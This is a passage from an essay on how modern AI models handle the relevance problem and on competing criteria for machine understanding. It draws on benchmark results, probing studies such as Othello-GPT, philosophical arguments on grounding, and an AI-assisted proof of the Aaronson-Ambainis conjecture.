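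A more basic limit is that the prompt lists only ten facts. Dennett's robots failed because they had far more to consider than they had time for, while a model can go through ten facts one at a time and comment on each. The prompt even tells it to divide them into relevant and irrelevant ones. The test shows that the better models of early 2025 could recognise relevance when someone put the candidates in front of them. (Oka's second task, about an imaginary object called a "kluben", concerned symbol grounding.)

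### Side effects, small kiwis and an opera house

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa and colleagues, 2024) tests models on questions with definite answers. The questions describe sequences of up to 19 actions in small worlds of the kind planners use, then ask about the resulting state or whether a further action is possible. Some involve indirect effects, the subject of the ramification problem. GPT-4o answered none of these correctly, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, got 18.4% right. Wu and Liu's models made the opposite mistake, sometimes changing objects that an action had left alone. The robot in the cup and spoon example has to avoid both mistakes.

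Irrelevant details also led models to make mistakes. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added such details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Across the models tested, details like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

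This mistake is understandable because textbook problems rarely mention a number that the pupil doesn't need. Sperber and Wilson would add that people generally mention things because they are worth the listener's attention. It is therefore reasonable for a model trained on such texts to treat the five as relevant. But this is a shortcut based on what people usually include, and a reader who understood the story would see that a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

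*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested whether models could find a relevant fact that shares no words with the question. In one example, a long text mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly on short texts, but only 69.7% on texts of about 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts.

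The decline may result from how attention is computed. A token that matches the question's wording can get a very high score, while a token connected to it only through something the model knows may get a lower one. The lower score is enough in a short text, but in a long one the token shares attention with tens of thousands of others. Modarressi and colleagues also attributed the decline to attention becoming more difficult in long texts when there are no literal matches.

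These failures all come from models that are now about two years old, so the percentages are out of date. The tests are still useful because they distinguish between different errors. A model can miss a consequence, use a fact it should ignore, or overlook a fact because it is worded differently, and a high score for avoiding one of these errors is little evidence that it avoids the others.

Newer results mostly come from larger tasks that combine all three. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores on WANDR, a test of searching for information, of 82.1% for Fable 5.2 and 68.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the part that Anthropic ran. Neither test isolates relevance, but a model that regularly followed up the wrong details would be unlikely to do well on them.

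### Long tasks and paid work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's original results showed the length of task that the best models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

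Most of these are software tasks. A program may have thousands of files, and a fault that appears in one can come from another that seems unrelated. The model has to choose which files to open without being given a short list of candidates, notice when a result bears on something it did hours earlier, and leave most of the program alone. A model that can't do this reasonably well is unlikely to finish a long task.

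The trend in AI time horizons is better established than the exact lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

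A program can also check the answers to these tasks, which makes it easier to train models on similar ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked in this way. METR has therefore added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year ago.

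Designing a useful evaluation looks like a harder case of the relevance problem. The designer has to work out which of countless possible questions would yield something researchers need to know, and the instructions can't list what makes a question worth asking. But a poor design may also come from a lack of ideas, or from not knowing what METR's staff had already tried, so the result doesn't show that the models are poor at judging relevance.

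Work inside companies shows a similar gap. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's finding that its models do less well on real tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with task lengths estimated by converting a general capability score into METR's units. For 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios may be far off, because the comparison uses two different sets of tasks and a conversion between scales, but only a very large error would remove the gap. A colleague's request often depends on things nobody wrote down, and a mechanism that selects from text can't select what isn't there.

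The Remote Labor Index tests models on paid freelance projects, such as design work. It counts how often the result is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's results for November 2026 are:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
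| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year makes it hard to argue that learned systems can only handle situations their designers prepared for. The projects came from real clients, and each has its own files and requirements. Still, the best model falls short on more than half of them. The index doesn't separate projects on which a model overlooked something from those on which it knew what to do but did it badly, so we can't use it to measure how much of the shortfall comes from failing to recognize what was relevant.

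### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, described one called π0.5 in 2025. The company trained the model on data from robots in many homes and on pictures and text from the web, then ran it on robots in homes that were not in the training data. When told to clean a kitchen, the model first produces a smaller step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for that step.

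Nobody had given these robots a list of the objects in the room or a rule connecting plates with sinks. They go well beyond Brooks's robots in this respect, which responded to features their designers had picked out. They also respond to the same plate with different movements when their instructions differ, so they have at least some of the sensitivity to context that Dreyfus found missing.

They share one limitation with Brooks's robots. π0.5 acts mainly on what its cameras show at the moment, and its designers suggested giving it more memory for tasks such as remembering where things are kept. If someone has put the spoon in a closed drawer, such a robot may have no record of where it is.

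General models are also getting better at controlling robots. In RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran internally, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Such a model could apply its wide knowledge of the world to a task, including the fact that a bomb can destroy a battery. But a simulation contains only what its programmers put in, so these scores are better evidence that a model can plan and carry out movements than that it can handle the surprises of a real kitchen.

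### Solved, avoided or unexplained

The claim that neural networks have dealt with the frame problem can mean several things. Networks are best described as avoiding the logical frame problem. The designers of a language model don't write axioms about actions, so they can't use them to prove how an agent will behave. Guaranteeing that an agent won't overwrite a file it hasn't read requires a formal theory like Ji's, which still uses the solutions of the 1990s.

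The relevance problem is different, because a network can't work without selecting what is relevant. Chow's standard for solving the problem is to consider mostly relevant information in a reasonable time. By that standard, the best systems have solved it in practice for a wide range of software and mathematics. For open-ended work, the results on the Remote Labor Index and METR's judgement tasks support only the claim that the systems often succeed and are improving quickly.

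This success doesn't explain how the selection works. Researchers can see that the weight from "it" to "wagon" is 0.94 and calculate where the number came from, but they still have to explain why training on text produces queries and keys that pick out useful things in situations the text never described. Dennett might call the result a cognitive wheel, since a mechanism that compares every token with every earlier one need not resemble anything in a brain.

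How much this matters depends on what someone wanted from a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that classical AI is immune to the objections of Fodor and Dreyfus if its goal is only to make better programs, and so are neural networks. Someone who wants to know how people think of the football game when they wonder about the beer has learned that a physical system can acquire a similar ability through training. That counts against the view that no computation could do it. But Fodor aimed his argument at classical computation, so he could have accepted the success of networks without giving up the argument.

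## Competing criteria for machine understanding

In November 2026 a startup announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gave good reasons for believing the proof and admitted that he hadn't understood it yet. Did the AI system understand it? No accepted theory of machine understanding can answer this, because people use at least four criteria, which give different verdicts on the same system:

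- **Performance:** a system understands a subject if it can use what it knows about the subject flexibly.
- **Internal structure:** it understands a subject if it has built a model of the subject and uses that model.
- **Reference:** it understands only if its internal states have the right connection to things in the world.
- **Embodiment, commitment or experience:** it understands only if it has a body, answers for what it says, or is conscious.

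People usually propose performance or internal structure as sufficient for understanding and the other criteria as necessary, so someone can accept more than one criterion.

### Using knowledge flexibly

One criterion for understanding is performance. Teachers use it when they test whether a pupil understands fractions by setting a problem the pupil hasn't seen before. Alan Turing proposed something similar for machines in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their typed answers could pass for a person's. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite the contemporary philosophers Alison Hills and Henk de Regt, who link understanding to the ability to cope with new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different. For language models, the best evidence of this kind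 is their success on long software tasks and paid freelance projects, which no model could complete just by repeating memorised answers.

But a system can succeed in some other way. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Nobody could build the table, but a machine that had it would give sensible answers without working anything out.

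In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse known as Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He did this by watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. He couldn't answer correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses a horse of this kind as a cautionary tale in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and should adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Unlike babies and animals, a language model can produce an explanation of how it reached an answer, but it learned from countless human explanations and may give one that has little to do with what happened inside it. A better experiment changes the task so that a shortcut and real competence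 lead to different answers. The questioner who didn't know the answer exposed the horse this way, and the arithmetic problem about undersized kiwis exposed some language models.

Better tests can rule out particular shortcuts, but Block's lookup table would pass any test short enough for its entries to cover. Anyone who denies that the table understands has to accept that understanding also depends on how a system produces its answers.

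### Building a model of the subject

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They look for such connections in the findings of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and distinguish three levels of understanding.

At the first level, a network connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they raised this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. At the second level, a network connects concepts into facts and tracks how those facts change. At the third, it finds a rule that unites many facts.

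The best-known evidence for the second level comes from experiments with the board game Othello in 2023. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour. Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves, even in games that opened with C5, all of which the researchers had left out of the training data.

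The network might have relied on statistics about which moves tend to follow which. To test this, the researchers trained probes, small separate programs that try to read a fact, such as what is on square E5, from the activity inside the network. The simplest kind of probe computes a score:

`score = w · x + b`

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the network's activity, and w and b are numbers the probe has learned. The dot means multiplying w and x entry by entry and adding the products, as attention does with a query and a key. A positive score means the fact holds.

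Simple probes did badly when Li's team trained them to tell whether a square was black, white or empty. More complex probes, which were small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%. But this result left room for doubt, because a complex probe may work out the answer itself from scattered information. A program built with knowledge of jet streams could find them in the data of a climate model that has no variable for them, and nobody would conclude that the climate model understands them. Neel Nanda and his colleagues then found that simple probes worked almost perfectly when trained to detect "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

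Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, so both teams intervened. For example, they altered the network's activity so that a black disc registered as white, then observed the next move. The network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which is strong evidence that it used its record of the board to choose moves. Without any frame axioms, Othello-GPT had learned what each move changes and what it leaves alone.

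The network didn't use this record consistently. Nanda's team found that it seemed to rely on the record less in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler methods were enough by then. A later study found rules that applied only to particular squares, and units that tracked how far the game had gone. Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, so success there doesn't guarantee that a network could keep track of what happens in a kitchen.

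For the third level, Beckmann and Queloz turn to a network that Nanda and others trained on addition "modulo 113", in which the numbers wrap round to zero after 112, like hours on a clock. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all the new sums right. The researchers found that it had come to treat numbers as angles and to add them with the formulas of trigonometry, including:

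`cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b`

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the wrapping happens automatically. The network did this on several circles that turned at different speeds, because nearby answers are hard to tell apart on a single slow circle.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding. That seems too generous. A pocket calculator also applies a general rule to sums it has never been given, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. They could reply that the network learned its rule from examples. But an exact copy of the finished network would contain the same circuit without having learned anything, so the reply implies that understanding depends on a system's history as well as its structure.

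Their own main reservation is that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude 3.5 used several methods in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92, another found that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. Researchers have also found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises are absurd. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruit.

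Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but think people are better at overriding them in favour of a simpler explanation. They recommend asking which mechanisms produced a particular answer instead of whether language models in general understand. This is good advice, but it makes the criterion hard to apply, because a large model may have thousands of mechanisms and somebody has to work out which of them mattered.

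### The octopus and the world

A system could have an accurate internal model without its states being about anything. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that this is true of a network trained only on text. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who telegraph each other. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself.

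Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked about something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out that language models often answered such questions plausibly by 2023. They therefore assume that the octopus might never make a mistake. The argument then changes from a prediction about what the octopus can do to a claim that even perfect replies about coconuts would have no meaning of their own, because the octopus has no connection to coconuts.

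The vector grounding problem is this difficulty applied to networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call grounding. A representation of a dog might have a connection to:

- actual dogs (referential grounding)
- sights, sounds and movements (sensorimotor grounding)
- other words, such as "pet" (relational grounding)
- what another speaker means by the word (communicative grounding)
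- a store of facts about dogs (epistemic grounding)

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, since each of the others connects one representation to another.

Their answer draws on the causal and historical theories of content that philosophers developed for minds. On the causal theory, most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to someone who had. A language model can be another link in this chain. The historical part of the answer relies on training with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. This training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure and not just an unlikely string of words.

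The historical part has a weakness, because people can reward only what they believe to be true. Training might therefore give a model the function of producing what its raters believe rather than what is true. The two usually coincide, and philosophers' theories of content have struggled with similar cases, since cows usually, but not always, cause "cow" thoughts. A proof checker is a better source of reward because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

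Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Successful grounding would at least remove one reason for denying that models understand.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that models get around the grounding problem instead of solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults and interprets reliable writing. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. For a person in situation h, the model's answer is sound if:

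`P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)`

This means that every claim people find in the answer is one that an ideal human reader could have drawn from the writing. Any other claim counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. For example, a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna fails by this criterion when it gives correct advice about Python code, because Klarna's documents don't support the advice.

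In Floridi and colleagues' diagram, an arrow for experience leads from people to the world, but the model's route has no such arrow. They conclude that whatever connection a model has to Paris or snow belongs to the people who wrote about them. Adding pictures doesn't change this, since a photograph is another human record. They describe the model as a parasite on meanings that people have established.

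Floridi and colleagues agree with Mollo and Millière about most of the facts. Both accept that models learn from human writing and are linked to the world through people. They disagree about whether an indirect link counts. Mollo and Millière have the better case, because most of what anybody says about uranium or ancient Rome depends on indirect links. Floridi and colleagues can answer that a person has first-hand experience of other things to build on. That is true, but it means they require experience as well as a link to the world.

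Oka tried to test grounding with an invented object, the "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. Oka asks a model to imagine a story about klubens, to describe what inner traits would show up as warmth and elasticity if a kluben had emotions, and to explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light and whether that explanation fits the story. The scoring covers accuracy, introspection, creativity, logic, fit with the context, and style. Several commercial models consistently did well.

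The task can show that a model combines familiar ideas into a new one and keeps its account consistent, which a table of old sentences couldn't do, but it can't show reference, because there are no klubens. On Harnad's view, "kluben" could get its meaning from "warm" and "soft", as "zebra" does from "horse" and "stripes", but only if "warm" and "soft" already mean something to the model, which is disputed. The octopus might also do well on the task.

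### A body, accountability or consciousness

Floridi and colleagues give three further reasons for denying that models understand. One is that much of what people know comes from having bodies. Someone who understands "grasp" knows what it is like to close their fingers round an object, adjust their grip and find it too heavy to lift.

Mollo and Millière reply with a thought experiment. Suppose that implants recorded everything millions of people sensed and every movement they made from birth. A network trained to predict these recordings would connect "football" with the sight of the pitch and the movements of kicking. But it would still be predicting data from other people's lives, as a language model does. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. This doesn't prove that understanding never requires one. Knowing how a heavy suitcase feels plausibly requires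 a body, but it is much less plausible that understanding prime numbers does.

The second reason concerns commitment. The philosopher Robert Brandom, building on Wilfrid Sellars, holds that a person who asserts that snow is white takes on a commitment. Others may ask for reasons and hold the person responsible if the claim is wrong. Floridi and colleagues argue that a model can't take part in this practice, so the responsibility falls on whoever designs or uses it. Reto Gubelmann had argued that training with feedback already brings models into practices governed by norms. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason.

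That answer is circular because it assumes a position on whether models understand, which is the question. The requirement also gives odd results if it means that someone must actually be called on to give reasons. A mathematician who proves a theorem, tells nobody and dies the next day surely understood it. Brandom could say that she could have defended it if asked. But then the requirement is an ability to give and assess reasons, which performance tests can measure.

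Experience is the third reason, and the hardest to assess. Floridi and colleagues say that even a robot with cameras and arms only processes representations of sensor data, whereas people experience the world. The human eye also turns light into signals, so the difference has to be that people are conscious of something as a result. Consciousness isn't enough for understanding, because the man in Searle's Chinese room is conscious and still understands no Chinese. It may be necessary, but there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, so this criterion can't decide any disputed case at present.

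### Who understood the proof?

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits, each either 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives this one as an illustration:

`f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃`

A bit's influence is the squared change in f from flipping it, averaged over all possible settings of the bits. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect when x₂ is 0, so its influence is the average of 0.04 and 0, which is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02.

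The degree d of a polynomial is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. According to the conjecture, if the polynomial's value varies by more than some fixed amount, at least one bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, however many bits there are. The proof gives a bound of roughly 1/d⁶.

The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the most influential unread bit until the rest hardly affect the result. The theorem guarantees that this won't take too many readings for most inputs. So quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than ordinary computers.

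PSI ran its research system with copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The proof builds on earlier ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August studied the proof and told PSI that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". They have since written an exposition for other experts.

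Judged by performance, the system has a very strong claim to understand this mathematics. Nobody had a proof, so no questioner could have revealed the answer and no lookup table could have contained it. The system also improved the result twice while working on related problems. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model, because Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed.

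It is not yet known whether the model meets the internal-structure criterion. A correct proof isn't enough, since Lean checked every step and few people would say that Lean understood the argument. Justified confidence isn't enough either, since Aaronson had it before he understood the proof. The four readers also grasped how the parts of the proof work together. To find out whether the model did too, researchers would need an experiment like the one on Othello. They could look for internal states that track influence, change them, and see whether the next steps of the proof change to match. Outside researchers can't do this with an unreleased model.

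Reference works differently for mathematical terms than for "coconut". Nobody has seen or touched a polynomial in a thousand variables, so the model's lack of senses is no special disadvantage. Mollo and Millière allow that the meaning of "and" or "or" may consist entirely in its relations to other expressions, which a model could learn from text. If the same is true of "polynomial" and "influence", the model may have all the grounding those words need. Perhaps only the application to quantum computers requires a link to physical things.

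A new proof is also a problem for the soundness test of Floridi and colleagues. If their ideal reader can draw every logical consequence of existing mathematics, the theorem was already in the human set when the model proved it. If the reader can draw only the consequences people had worked out, the proof was a hallucination until people understood it. The first reading is more sensible, but it makes the human standard very different from what any human can do.

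The system had no human body, and PSI would have been responsible for any mistake. Anyone who thinks understanding requires a human-like body or personal responsibility will therefore say that the system understood nothing, however good the proof is. Whether it experienced anything is unknown.

Some of these disagreements would disappear if people had more information, and others would not:

| Criterion | Question of fact | Question about the word "understand" |
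|---|---|---|
| Performance | Can the system explain the proof and adapt its ideas to new problems? | Is being able to do this enough? |
| Internal structure | Which mechanisms produced the proof? | How much of the work may shortcuts do? |
| Reference | What did training reward, and what do the model's states respond to? | Does understanding require a link to the world, and may people supply it? |
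| Body and commitment | What can the system sense, do and defend? | Must someone who understands have a body or bear responsibility? |
| Experience | Is the system conscious? | Would an unconscious system that did everything else still lack understanding? |

Not everything in the last column is a matter of taste. For instance, theories of content have to explain how a thought can be mistaken, and some do this better than others. But two people could agree on every answer in the middle column and still disagree about whether the system understood the proof, and no further experiment would settle the disagreement.

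They might do better to ask what they need the word "understanding" for. People often ask whether someone understands a subject because they want to know how far to rely on that person. Lean has largely removed that need for this proof, since anyone can trust the result without settling what the model understood. A doctor who uses a model to interpret an unusual scan has no such check. Evidence about the model's internal structure would help her judge whether it is likely to fail on this patient, but knowing whether it is conscious would help very little. Who is responsible for a mistake is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on how good the model is.
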